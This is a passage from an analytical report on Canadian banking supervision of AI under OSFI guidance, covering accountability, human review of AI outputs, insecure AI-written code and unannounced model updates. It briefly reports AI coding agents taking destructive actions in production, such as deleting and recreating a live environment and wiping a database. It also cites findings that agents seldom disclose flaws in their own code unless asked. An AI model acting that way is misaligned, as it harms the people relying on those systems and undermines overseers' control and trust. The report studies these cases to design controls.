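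Two cases show where the readings differ. In the first, a bank ignores a practice but meets the guideline another way. OSFI suggests "short-lived credentials" for agents, meaning passwords or digital keys that soon expire. The bank gives its mortgage agent a permanent key, but stores it in a secure vault, restricts it to files due for renewal, and monitors its use continuously. B-13 mentions vaults, minimal access and monitoring, but not keys that expire quickly. On McCarthy Tétrault's reading, the bank has done enough if these controls work. On FundMore's, an examiner will ask why the key does not expire, and the bank will need an answer. Both can be right, since a good answer should satisfy an examiner who judges outcomes. An adverse finding would need a better reason than the missing practice, such as that an attacker could use a stolen key for months.

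In the other case, a bank adopts all 33 practices and still falls short of B-13. Its agent enters wrong incomes in hundreds of mortgage files. The bank follows its tested response plan, switches to manual processing and corrects the files, but never investigates the cause. A month later the agent makes the same errors. Under Principle 10, the bank should have looked for the root cause and used what it learned to prevent a repeat. Under McCarthy Tétrault's approach, the bank would return to the guideline, where it could find that expectation. A bank that worked only from FundMore's checklist could miss it, because neither FundMore nor OSFI's bulletin mentions root causes.

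The lens therefore better describes the standard an institution has to meet, and the checklist is a reasonable way to prepare for a supervisor's visit. FundMore's most useful suggestion is to take one AI system and write down who owns it, what identity and tools it has, what data it can reach, where a person must approve its actions, and how staff would manage without it. A bank that cannot answer those questions probably already has a problem under B-13.

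The two readings conflict most over practices that go further than the guidelines. For example, OSFI suggests using frontier AI models to speed up software repairs, while under B-13, institutions should repair flaws promptly by whatever means they choose. A bank that repairs flaws promptly without AI has met that expectation. An examiner might encourage the bank to try the new tools, but would have little basis for a finding against it unless OSFI added that requirement to a guideline or to the safety code it was considering in October.

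## Human responsibility for AI errors and decisions

Much of OSFI's advice under the July bulletin's first two themes relies on people to answer for AI systems and check their output. Naming owners takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile. Human oversight is less certain to work, because it depends on people noticing when an AI system is wrong. Recent studies suggest that reviewers catch many errors but miss enough that a bank also needs automatic checks. From May 2027, Guideline E-23 will set firmer expectations for institutions on many of these points, and it very probably covers AI agents built on another company's model.

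### Who answers for an AI system

Suppose a lender's AI agent enters the wrong incomes in hundreds of mortgage files. The technology department runs the agent, the mortgage department uses it, the risk department approved it, and an outside company supplied the model. Each can plausibly blame another. OSFI's remedy is to "define ownership across the AI lifecycle", from the decision to build or buy a system to its retirement.

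OSFI does not specify in the bulletin who the owners should be. Its *Guideline E-23* (2025) is more useful here because it divides responsibility for a model among several roles. The last column of the table shows how a bank might fill these roles for the mortgage agent.

| Role in E-23 | Responsibility | Possible holder |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Coordinates development, deployment and monitoring, and keeps the records | Head of mortgage operations |
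| Developer | Designs, evaluates and documents the model | Technology team, with the vendor |
| Reviewer | Checks the method, data and performance | Model risk team |
| Approver | Authorises use of the model | Model risk committee |
| User | Relies on the output in business decisions | Mortgage officers |

Under E-23, one unit can own, develop and use a model, but the review should be independent of the development. A whole unit can hold most of these roles, so a bank could comply and still have no single person to call. An American Banker opinion piece on the US rules proposes a stricter test, which is whether a bank could name the individual accountable for every agent in its critical processes "without making a phone call first". That seems a sensible standard for an agent that changes customers' files, because somebody may need to stop it within minutes.

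OSFI also suggests that institutions align their AI strategy with their risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk a board is willing to accept, and set "clear escalation triggers". A trigger is a threshold, fixed in advance, at which somebody must act. The board might tolerate an occasional misread pay slip but not an unauthorised change to a customer's interest rate. The agent's owner could then set a rule that if mortgage officers correct more than 2 percent of the agent's income figures in a day, the agent stops and the head of mortgages is told that afternoon. Without a number, staff have to decide during an incident whether it is bad enough to report, and the people who championed the project have a reason to delay reporting it.

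OSFI suggests adding AI to an institution's existing risk framework, alongside cyber, technology, model and supplier risks, so none of this requires a separate system. In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, similarly told its examiners not to treat AI as a distinct category of risk. It also said banks do not have to define a separate risk appetite for AI.

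Senior managers can set sensible limits only if they understand roughly what an AI system does. OSFI warns that gaps in their understanding "can lead to over-reliance on vendor-provided assessments". Suppose a vendor reports that its product reads 99 percent of pay slips correctly. An informed executive would ask whose pay slips the vendor used, whether any were in French, and how the product handles self-employed customers who have none. The vendor chose the test and has a commercial reason to report a good result. The bank could learn more by running the product on a few hundred past renewals for which it already knows the correct income. Executives therefore need only a fairly modest understanding of AI. They should know that an accuracy figure depends on the test used to produce it, but they don't have to know how to train a model.

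### The senior leader consultation

OSFI may soon expect institutions to be more precise about which executives answer for what. Its *Consultative document on a proposed senior leader regime* (2026), published on January 29, proposes that every institution maintain an "Accountability Framework" that maps each senior leader's responsibilities and sets standards for competence and integrity. "Senior leaders" would include directors, senior management and anyone else who reports directly to the chief executive or the board. They would regularly and formally confirm their roles, and their pay would depend partly on how well they governed. The institution would also need a process, including discipline, for dealing with lapses. The board would approve the framework, and the institution would send it to OSFI every year.

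OSFI gives new technologies as one reason for the proposal, though the proposal is not specifically about AI. It would still help in the case of the wrong incomes, because OSFI would already have a map showing which executive was responsible for mortgage operations and which for technology. But the map could leave a gap between them if nobody had decided who was responsible for the agent. It would also cover only the top of the organisation, while the person who runs an agent from day to day may be several levels below. A bank would need to ensure that this person reports to an executive who has accepted responsibility for the agent.

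OSFI's plan is milder than some of the foreign regimes it studied, which include those of the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore and Ireland. Regulators in some countries approve senior appointments, often after an interview, but OSFI does not intend to. The law firm Stikeman Elliott notes in *OSFI Launches Consultation on New Senior Leader Regime* that most of the detailed requirements are still open, and that an annual attestation by the board chair is only a possibility.

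The consultation ran for nine months and closed on October 31, 2026. OSFI linked its length partly to the decision to postpone a consultation on its wider corporate governance guideline, which dates from 2018. OSFI does not appear to have published a final regime since, so for now institutions have the 2018 guideline and the July bulletin's brief advice on ownership.

### How false outputs and data leaks arise

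A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, given the request and the patterns it learned in training. Nothing in that process forces it to check a statement against a record, so missing or contradictory data is a particular problem. If a customer's file contains no renewal rate, or two different ones, the model may supply a rate typical of renewal letters because it is a likely continuation, and state it as confidently as the real one. Giving the model the right document helps, but the model can still misread it or mix it up with another.

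McCarthy Tétrault notes that when an agent acts on a false output, the risk compounds with each action. If the mortgage agent reads a monthly income of $5,400 as $54,000, it may recommend a larger loan and draft an offer. The offer would be wrong even if the agent did every later step correctly.

Data can leak through an employee's prompt to a public chatbot, but OSFI also lists outputs, logs, outside providers and AI users. An agent that handles two customers with the same surname might put one customer's debts in the other's letter. The log of every prompt that a bank keeps for its auditors contains another copy of customers' incomes, which technicians may be able to read even if they cannot open the mortgage files. McCarthy Tétrault adds that consumer AI products carry a greater risk than business ones, partly because their terms may let the provider train models on what users type unless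 they opt out.

OSFI suggests several controls on data, which do different things about these two problems.

| Practice | Against false outputs | Against leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Data classification: labels that show how sensitive data is | Does little | Lets software keep confidential data out of unsuitable tools |
| Provenance: a record of where data came from and how it changed | Helps staff trace a wrong figure to its source | Helps staff work out which data escaped |
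| Approved sources: a limit on what the AI system may read | Keeps out unreliable or outdated material | Does little |
| Monitoring of prompts and outputs | Can flag a figure that conflicts with the bank's records | Can catch confidential data on its way in or out |

Using only approved sources does not prevent errors like the misread income. The pay slip is genuine, belongs to the right customer and came through the bank's own website, but the agent still misreads it. Recording provenance would help an employee find the mistake afterwards but would not prevent it. Automatic monitoring is more promising. A simple program could compare the rate in every draft letter with the rate in the bank's system and stop any letter where the two differ, which would be cheaper and more reliable than having a person do it. Incomes are harder to check because the pay slip may be the only current record,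 but the program could flag any income that is ten times last year's.

Monitoring prompts also creates a risk that OSFI does not discuss, because the bank usually has to store them, and OSFI names logs as a source of leaks. The bank should therefore restrict who can read the logs and delete them when it no longer needs them. OSFI's suggestion to prohibit sensitive data in public AI tools will work much better if employees have an approved tool that does the same job. Otherwise, some will probably keep using the public one.

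### When an AI output becomes a decision

OSFI suggests that institutions treat AI outputs "as inputs to decision-making rather than definitive outcomes". This is easy with a draft letter, because an employee has to read and send it. An agent's output is often an action, such as changing the income in a mortgage file, so there may be no point at which a person decides unless the bank creates one. For example, the bank could have the agent enter its figure in a separate field, where it has no effect until a mortgage officer accepts it.

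Even then, the AI system may make the decision in practice. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow et al., 2025), a study of consumer lending in Germany, discusses a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on credit scores from Schufa, a German credit agency. As the study explains it, a decision still counts as automated if the person making it "draws strongly" on the system's output. The ruling concerns European data protection law and does not bind Canadian banks, but it is a good test of whether a bank is following OSFI's advice. A mortgage officer can make a real decision if they see the pay slip beside the agent's figure and have the time and authority to reject that figure, but not if they see only the figure and an "accept" button.

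OSFI also wants "clear and auditable documentation" of how AI outputs contribute to final outcomes. A useful record would include what the agent proposed, what evidence the officer opened and what the officer decided. Over time, these records would show how often officers disagree with the agent. If an officer has accepted 3,000 proposals in a row, the agent may be excellent or the officer may have stopped checking its proposals. The bank could find out which by adding a few files with known errors.

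Human oversight can take place before, during or after an agent's action. If an officer approves each change beforehand, the officer can stop the very first error, but every file has to wait. If an employee supervises the agent as it works and can pause it, the first errors get through, but the employee can limit how many follow. However, an agent that changes 2,000 files in ten minutes may finish before anyone reacts. Review afterwards costs the least and can reveal patterns, such as repeated trouble with one employer's pay slips. It suits actions that the bank can reverse, such as changing a customer's recorded income. The bank cannot unsend an offer to a customer, so offers are better candidates for prior approval.

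### How well people catch AI errors

The main threat to human oversight is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The strength of this bias varies with the task, the screen design and whether people are accountable for the result.

Human oversight did not prevent discrimination by an AI model in an experiment that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to lend to or hire. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that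 used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants were still equally likely to follow either model.

The experiment only partly tests whether people catch errors. Participants in the banking group earned more if their chosen applicant repaid more, and the generic banking model was the more accurate of the two in the researchers' checks (92 percent against 85), so participants who wanted to earn more may have had good reason to follow it. The fieldwork also took place in 2023, with a conventional statistical model that could not write or take actions. Still, the finding matters for OSFI's advice because it suggests that warning people about a model's flaw may not change how they use it. In interviews, participants asked for better guidance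 on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's account of the study, recommends giving decision-makers such guidance, along with data on their own performance and possible biases.

The results were better in a trial of a task that closely resembles checking a mortgage file. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to review debt-collection cases from Los Angeles, with files averaging about 55 pages. In most such cases the borrower never responds, so court staff must check whether the lender has proved its claim. Some students, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that recommended a finding on each legal requirement and quoted the passages it relied on. They were right 5.3 percentage points more often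 than unaided students (a relative gain of 6.0 percent) and took 25.9 percent less time per requirement. They caught most of the assistant's errors but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right.

The quotations probably helped, because checking a quoted date is quicker than searching 55 pages for it. The trial cannot confirm this, because no group used the assistant without quotations. The students also had better conditions than most employees would, with 80 minutes of training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. A bank could cheaply provide a similar aid by showing officers the relevant line of the pay slip next to the agent's figure.

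AI advice can also mislead experts. In the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25 percent of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI, which corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times. Time pressure did not make changes to a wrong answer more common, but the experts' estimates were further off when they were hurried. These are simple counts from a fairly small sample, and a more accurate AI would presumably have led to a better ratio of corrections to new errors.

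The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. If a mortgage officer can accept an income figure with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, more wrong figures will probably get through.

Bank staff may do better than the average participant in such experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field, and the bias was much weaker in the other studies of that kind. Many of the studies that found bias used online workers, who had little stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. Mortgage officers' knowledge of their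 subject should help, but an officer with a daily quota also has a reason to hurry, so a bank should not assume that expertise will be enough.

### Whether review survives high volume

Suppose an agent makes 2,000 decisions a day and 1 percent of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60 percent of the 20 daily errors would miss 8 a day, or 2,000 over 250 working days. At four minutes per decision, the review would also take 133 hours a day, which is nearly 17 people working eight hours each without a break. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why human review does not make a fairly accurate system safe at this scale.

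Chains of actions make the problem worse. If a mortgage renewal takes ten steps, each 99 percent reliable, all ten succeed only about 90 percent of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904), assuming that the steps fail independently and no later step repairs an earlier error. About 190 of 2,000 renewals would then contain at least one error, compared with 20 if each renewal took a single step. A check on the final letter may come too late, because the letter can look reasonable even if the income is wrong. An officer would do better to check the income as soon as the agent reads it, before other calculations depend on it.

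Critics of human oversight argue that at such volumes review becomes a formality, in which employees click "accept" all day and the bank gains little except somebody to blame. Züger and colleagues call this rubber-stamping and say that people should not have to assume liability unless they have the means to influence the outcome. Worledge and colleagues found evidence of the problem in the Los Angeles court, where staff had about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, the court rejected none for failing those requirements, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Automation bias cannot explain the missed defects because the staff had no AI assistant, but heavy workloads probably can.

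The usual reply is that a bank can reserve human review for the decisions that matter most. OSFI's wording supports this, because it suggests human oversight for "material or high-impact decisions" rather than for every output. Züger and colleagues describe a similar practice at German banks for consumer loans of up to about €1 million. Software rates each application green, yellow or red. Front-desk staff generally approve green applications and reject red ones, while yellow ones go to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the software. Staff can also depart from the recommendation. In one case, a man had left his job ten months before his pension began, with enough severance pay to cover the gap. The software would have treated him as having no income, but an adviser could see that he and his partner could afford the loan.

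The researchers based this on a round table and interviews with 19 experts, so the study describes how such a system works but doesn't measure how many errors the analysts catch. The banks' software also followed fixed rules instead of using machine learning.

Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 decisions in the example are material, and that one of those 100 is wrong on an average day. If staff review all 2,000 in a hurry and catch 60 percent of the errors, they miss two material errors each working week. If they review only the 100, spending 20 minutes on each, they need a quarter of the time. If they then catch 90 percent of the errors, they miss only one material error every two weeks. However, they also miss all 19 errors in the other 1,900 decisions each day, up from about 8. This is a good trade if those errors are small and reversible and the bank has another way to find them.

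Selective review has two weaknesses, so institutions also need another way to find errors. First, a system that refers only the cases it classifies as unclear will not refer mistakes it makes with high confidence. If it misreads a pay slip and overstates a weak applicant's income, the application passes without review. Second, small errors can become material together, as when an agent misreads an employer's new pay slip in 300 files. Random checks are good at finding widespread errors like this. If 300 of a day's 2,000 files contain the error and reviewers recognise it only 60 percent of the time, checking 30 random files still gives a 94 percent chance of finding it that day.

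OSFI does not define "material". The OCC's advice to its examiners helps here by tying controls to the consequences of a failure, not to how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Some regulators also doubt that human checks on individual decisions deserve so much emphasis. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider overall accountability more important. Overall accountability is compatible with individual checks, because an executive who answers for the total number of wrong incomes has a good reason to pay for the random checks.

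### Guideline E-23 and AI agents

OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on May 1, 2027, defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI, that "processes input data to generate results". A model has an input component, a processing component that identifies relationships in the data, and a result component that presents the output in a useful form. Some institutions and other respondents complained during the consultation that the definition was too broad. OSFI replied in the letter accompanying the guideline that it had left it "intentionally broad".

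A language model that reads a pay slip and returns an income plainly fits E-23's definition of a model. It is less clear whether the whole mortgage agent does, because the agent also includes ordinary software, permissions and tools, and it changes files as well as presenting results. OSFI does not define "agent" in E-23. But it says there that models with "autonomous decision-making may become prevalent" and tells institutions to monitor them, so it almost certainly did not mean to exclude a model for acting on its results. Vendor-built models are not exempt either, since OSFI tells institutions to identify them too. The safest reading is that a bank should treat the agent and its purpose together as a model under E-23, and rely on B-13 for its permissions and tools.

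An institution must identify all its models and enter those with more than negligible risk in an inventory. Each entry includes the model's owner, version, data sources, limitations and approved uses. If the mortgage department began to use its agent for business loans, staff could see from the inventory that this use had not been approved. Some respondents asked whether they could exclude low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT, from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI gave no blanket exemption but lets institutions rate a model's risk according to how they use it. The same language model could therefore have a negligible rating when it summarises meeting notes and a high one when it reads incomes.

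The rating depends on factors such as financial impact, effects on customers, complexity, data reliability and the model's autonomy. A higher rating means more frequent review, fuller documentation, closer monitoring and more senior approval. OSFI wants the rating to reflect inherent risk, the risk before an institution applies controls. A bank should therefore not give its agent a low rating merely because an officer checks the results. The distinction is somewhat ambiguous, because an agent that has to wait for approval is arguably less autonomous. The OCC, by contrast, says banks may consider the degree of human oversight when they classify a system's risk. OSFI's approach seems safer, given how unevenly people catch AI errors.

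E-23 then covers each stage of a model's life. The bank would explain why it needs the mortgage agent, check the data, and have independent reviewers test the agent before a responsible person or committee approves it. Once the agent is in use, the bank would track its performance against set thresholds and have a plan for when it fails. After retiring the agent, the bank would keep it for a time as a fallback or benchmark.

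OSFI asks for additional care with autonomous models but gives few details. Owners should consider whether such a model needs "alternative controls", and monitoring should include processes for handling decisions a model makes by itself and changes it makes to its own settings. For models that keep learning, institutions have to decide for themselves how much change requires a new review. Under E-23, the necessary level of explanation for a model's results can vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy and its effect on customers. Friesen (2026) therefore put it a little too strongly in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, writing in July that banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions.

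Vendor models will probably cause the most difficulty. A bank usually cannot inspect a language model's training data or inner workings, and respondents told OSFI that some vendors refuse to share enough documentation. OSFI made no exception for vendor models and said it is up to each institution to get what it needs. It also expects institutions to check whether a vendor's product gives appropriate responses. A bank can do this without the vendor's help by running the agent on old files with known answers. If the product relies on another company's language model, the bank's review should take that model into account.

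In April, US regulators limited their guidance on models to methods that produce "quantitative estimates" and excluded generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's November framework for examiners now covers those systems, but it does not create supervisory expectations for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). From May, a Canadian bank may therefore have to rate, review and monitor a mortgage agent as a model in Canada, even though the US guidance on models does not apply to the same agent at its US subsidiary.

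## AI-written code and changes in AI systems

The bulletin's theme on software development and change combines two problems that can occur independently. The first is that AI tools may write insecure code for an institution, and agents may release it. The second is that an AI system already in use may start to behave differently because somebody has updated its prompt, model, data, tools or an outside service. Current AI tools write insecure code often enough that a bank should check all AI-written code before release, though it is unclear whether these tools do worse than human programmers on ordinary work. Changes in behaviour have received less study and are probably easier to miss, because the bank may not have changed anything itself.

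### How insecure code arises

OSFI attributes insecure code to "flawed or unsafe patterns from training data". A language model learns to program from existing code, so it can reproduce common mistakes. For example, if a programmer asks for a web page where mortgage customers can open their documents by file name, the model may write code that opens whatever file the customer names. The code would pass ordinary tests, but an attacker could open another customer's file by typing its location. This flaw is called path traversal. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) found that it was the most common security issue in AI-written changes to public software projects.

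A bank's own older software is another source of insecure code, which OSFI does not mention. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each agent did each task twice, once when code with a similar purpose elsewhere in the project was secure and once when it was insecure. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the existing code was insecure. The gap was only 7.8 points in 96 web programming tasks where agents did not need the neighbouring code.

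The researchers chose places with known flaws, so these figures don't measure how often agents write insecure code in general. They matter to banks because banks tend to have a lot of old code. They also suggest that OSFI's advice to "use trusted data sources to train AI models" will do little for a bank that rents its coding tool, because the supplier has already trained the model. The bank would do better to fix its own old code before agents copy it.

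### How often AI code is insecure

Veracode, which sells tools for finding software flaws, tested more than 100 models on 80 coding tasks in 2025. The models introduced a flaw in 45 percent of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports a failure rate of 44 percent a year later. The best model, GPT-5.5, failed 32 percent of the time. The failure rate was 70 percent in Java, which many banks use heavily. Veracode tested the models without security instructions, agent tools or human review, so a careful bank should get better results.

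*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested complete coding agents on 186 tasks built from features that human programmers had once written with a security flaw. Functional tests checked whether the agent's code worked, and security tests checked whether it also avoided the flaw. The best agent produced working code in 57 percent of tasks and secure code in 11.8 percent.

Newer agents do much better. Endor Labs, which sells security software for coding agents, extends the same test in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and keeps adding models. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports that in September, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote working code in 87.2 percent of tasks and secure code in 37.4 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.1 and 34.1 percent. Of Fable's 156 working solutions, 67 were secure, so a bank that released all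 the working code would have released a flaw more than half the time. In one task, safe and unsafe code differed only in the order of two lines, and both passed the functional tests.

Human programmers got every one of these tasks wrong at first, so the tasks are unusually hard. The results are therefore poor evidence that AI writes worse code than people do, though they are still good evidence that working code may be insecure.

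Studies of real projects disagree on whether agents' code has more security flaws than people's. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions that developers had agreed to share. When agents wrote at least 99 percent of the code, a scanner found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. But *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found suspicious patterns in 2.9 percent of the changes that agents proposed to public projects and in 4.6 percent of those that people proposed. Kraishan's data end in July 2025, so they cover older agents. Both studies relied on software that flags suspicious code without confirming that anyone could exploit it.

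Human involvement may explain part of the difference. Kraishan studied established projects, where people may have given agents small, well-defined jobs. In the data from Baumann and colleagues, code that people and agents wrote together had 0.15 flaws per 1,000 lines, close to the human rate. But people may choose to work alone or with an agent depending on the job, so this doesn't prove that their involvement made the code safer.

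### AI as a reviewer and repairer

AI also finds and fixes flaws. Baumann and colleagues found that changes with AI-written code removed 0.08 flaws per 1,000 lines, twice the rate of changes that people wrote alone. But across 302,600 AI-written changes, Liu and colleagues counted about 1.5 new security issues for each one fixed. Even changes meant to improve security can add flaws. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) examined 675 such changes proposed by agents and found recurring weaknesses, including path traversal.

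Asking agents to review their own code can make them much more likely to report flaws. When Sun and colleagues asked agents whether the insecure code they had just written contained any bugs, the agents identified the flaw 69.9 percent of the time. When not asked, they rarely warned anyone. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

Clear security requirements also seem to help. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes three runs of 28 tasks each, in which the share of working programs that were secure rose from 65 to 85 percent, from 70 to 91 percent and from 75 to 83 percent. In the last run, however, fewer programs worked, and the number that were both working and secure fell from 18 to 15.

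OSFI's suggestion to check AI-generated code for vulnerabilities before release is therefore well supported. A bank should state its security requirements, scan the code, ask for a separate AI review and write tests that simulate attacks. None of these will catch everything, so important changes also need a knowledgeable human reviewer.

### When an agent can release code

OSFI is also concerned that an agent may put defective code into production, the live systems that customers and staff use. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes an engineer who lost his data while using Claude Code to update a website.

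In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use to track their costs. Kiro deleted and recreated the system's environment, causing a 13-hour interruption, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters summarised. Amazon blamed user error and said the affected service was a minor one. It also said, correctly, that misconfigured access controls can cause incidents with any developer tool. But The Decoder reported that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production, though The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counts as a "peer".

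Under Principle 8 of B-13, institutions should ensure that "the same person cannot develop, authorize, execute and move code" between test and production systems. OSFI wrote this before coding agents were common. Suppose an engineer at a bank uses one agent to write a change to the mortgage website, a second to review it and a third to release it. Read literally, the rule might allow this, since no person did all three jobs. But its purpose is to prevent unauthorised changes, and here the engineer, or an attacker who took over the engineer's account, would control every step.

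The three agents may also have the same weaknesses, especially if they use the same model. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, agents missed about 30 percent of their own flaws even when asked to look for them. A reviewing agent that starts afresh might do better, and one from another supplier would probably miss somewhat different flaws. Using either kind of reviewer would not reduce the engineer's control.

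A bank should therefore treat an AI review as a test, and someone who did not instruct the agents should approve the release. The agent that writes the code should not have permission to approve or release it. For low-risk changes, such as new wording on a help page, an independent person could approve the rules for automatic release in advance, as long as neither the engineer nor the agents can edit them. This fits OSFI's suggestion of checkpoints for "high-risk actions". B-13 makes no explicit exception for small changes, but OSFI wants institutions to apply it from "a risk-based perspective". The bank should also record who instructed the agent, which model version wrote the code and who approved it, because B-13 calls for changes to be traceable.

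### What happens when a supplier updates a model

Suppose a bank offers travel insurance with its credit cards, and an AI assistant answers customers' questions about claims. The assistant consists of a rented model, the bank's prompt, the policy documents and a tool for transferring customers to a claims officer. In the prompt, the bank tells the assistant to transfer unclear cases.

One night the supplier replaces the model with a newer version under the same name. The bank has changed nothing and the assistant still answers promptly, so no alarm goes off. The next day a customer asks whether she can claim for a trip she cancelled because her employer withdrew her leave. The policy has no clause on withdrawn leave. The old model would have classed the case as unclear and transferred her to an officer, but the new one replies that she has no cover. She never files a claim, although an officer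 might have found that another clause applied. Over the next month, transfers fall from 20 to 12 percent of conversations. A manager could easily mistake this for an improvement, since the officers have less work.

| Control | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Version control: a dated record of prompts, documents, settings and model versions | Changes by the bank's own staff, which they could then reverse | The supplier's update, unless the bank tracks the exact model version |
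| Regression tests: questions with known good answers, which staff rerun after a change | A wrong new answer to any question in the set | Other questions, and updates that staff don't know about |
| Edge-case tests: unusual or difficult questions | Errors in rare cases that staff thought of, perhaps including withdrawn leave | Cases that nobody thought of |
| Approval checkpoint: a person's permission before a change goes live | An announced update that performs badly in tests | An unannounced update, or an error that the tests did not reveal |

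Unannounced updates are the largest gap. The bank can reduce it by choosing a supplier that offers fixed, dated versions of its models, although suppliers eventually retire old versions. It should also run regression tests every night, not only after a known change. If an update made 2 percent of answers wrong at random, a test with 100 questions would have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87). But if all the errors concerned withdrawn leave and no test question covered it, the test would find none of them. The bank should also monitor transfers and investigate any sudden change, even one that appears to be an improvement.

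Some evidence from coding suggests that small changes to an AI system can have large effects. Compagna (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, running in the coding tool Claude Code, wrote secure code in 19.0 percent of Endor Labs' tasks. Endor Labs reported that the same model scored just under 30 percent in another tool, Cursor. When Sun and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt telling GPT-5.6 Sol to follow a project's existing style, the gap between its results with secure and insecure surrounding code grew from 49 to 55 points. These results don't show how much a claims assistant would change, but they are a good reason to test one after any update.

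An AI system can also go wrong when the documents it relies on become outdated. Amazon's retail website had several outages in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that, according to Amazon, one of them involved an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Version control would not reveal this problem, because the document itself has not changed. The claims assistant would have the same problem if the bank revised its insurance policy and left the old one among the assistant's documents. Each document should therefore have an owner and a review date.

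### How B-13 applies to these changes

If the bank treats the claims assistant as a controlled technology asset, as OSFI suggests, it should investigate any departure from the assistant's approved configuration. Principle 5 therefore matters as well as Principles 6 to 9. The approved configuration should include the model version, prompt, documents and transfer tool, so the supplier's update counts as a departure even though the model's name is the same.

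Principle 6 concerns technology projects, so the bank should decide before launch who will maintain and pay for the regression tests. Under Principle 7, it should assess the security of software it acquires as well as software it writes. Under Principle 8, it should test and approve changes before they go live and verify them afterward. Under Principle 9, it should test patches before installing them. A supplier's model update is much like a patch, except that it may reach customers before the bank can test it. A bank that accepts updates it can't test first would struggle to meet Principle 8, even if its own procedures are good.

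### Whether the checks cost too much

Checks take time, and speed is the main attraction of AI coding. Haynes calculates that the Fable 5.1 test cost $672 in computing. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spent half an hour on each of the 156 working solutions, the review would cost $7,800. Haynes correctly argues that review becomes a larger share of the cost as AI gets cheaper, but people's code needs review too. At the same rate, a solution that took a programmer four hours to write and a colleague half an hour to review would cost $450, compared with about $54 for the agent's version with the same review. The saving would be smaller once the reviewer sent back the insecure solutions, but it would probably still be large.

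Delay may be a bigger problem than cost. Kraishan found that changes from Claude Code waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for changes from other agents, probably because Claude Code's changes were much larger. A bank could shorten the wait by having agents submit smaller changes. Automation bias is also a risk. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research in which developers rated AI code as more secure than human code, despite evidence to the contrary.

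Leaving more of the work to agents does not always save time. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, people and agents working together took a median of 5.5 minutes per 100 lines of finished code. Sessions in which agents wrote nearly everything took 10.7 minutes and cost about three times as much. These times exclude work people did before and after a session, and the two kinds of session may have involved different tasks.

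After its outages, Amazon promised in an internal note to add "controlled friction" to changes to the most critical parts of its retail site, according to Roytburg. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. A bank could also slow down changes to its most critical systems, which would include logins, payments and customer records. Automatic scans are cheap enough to run on every change, and the bank can save its engineers' time for changes that could expose a customer's data or move money.

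## What AI agents may access and do

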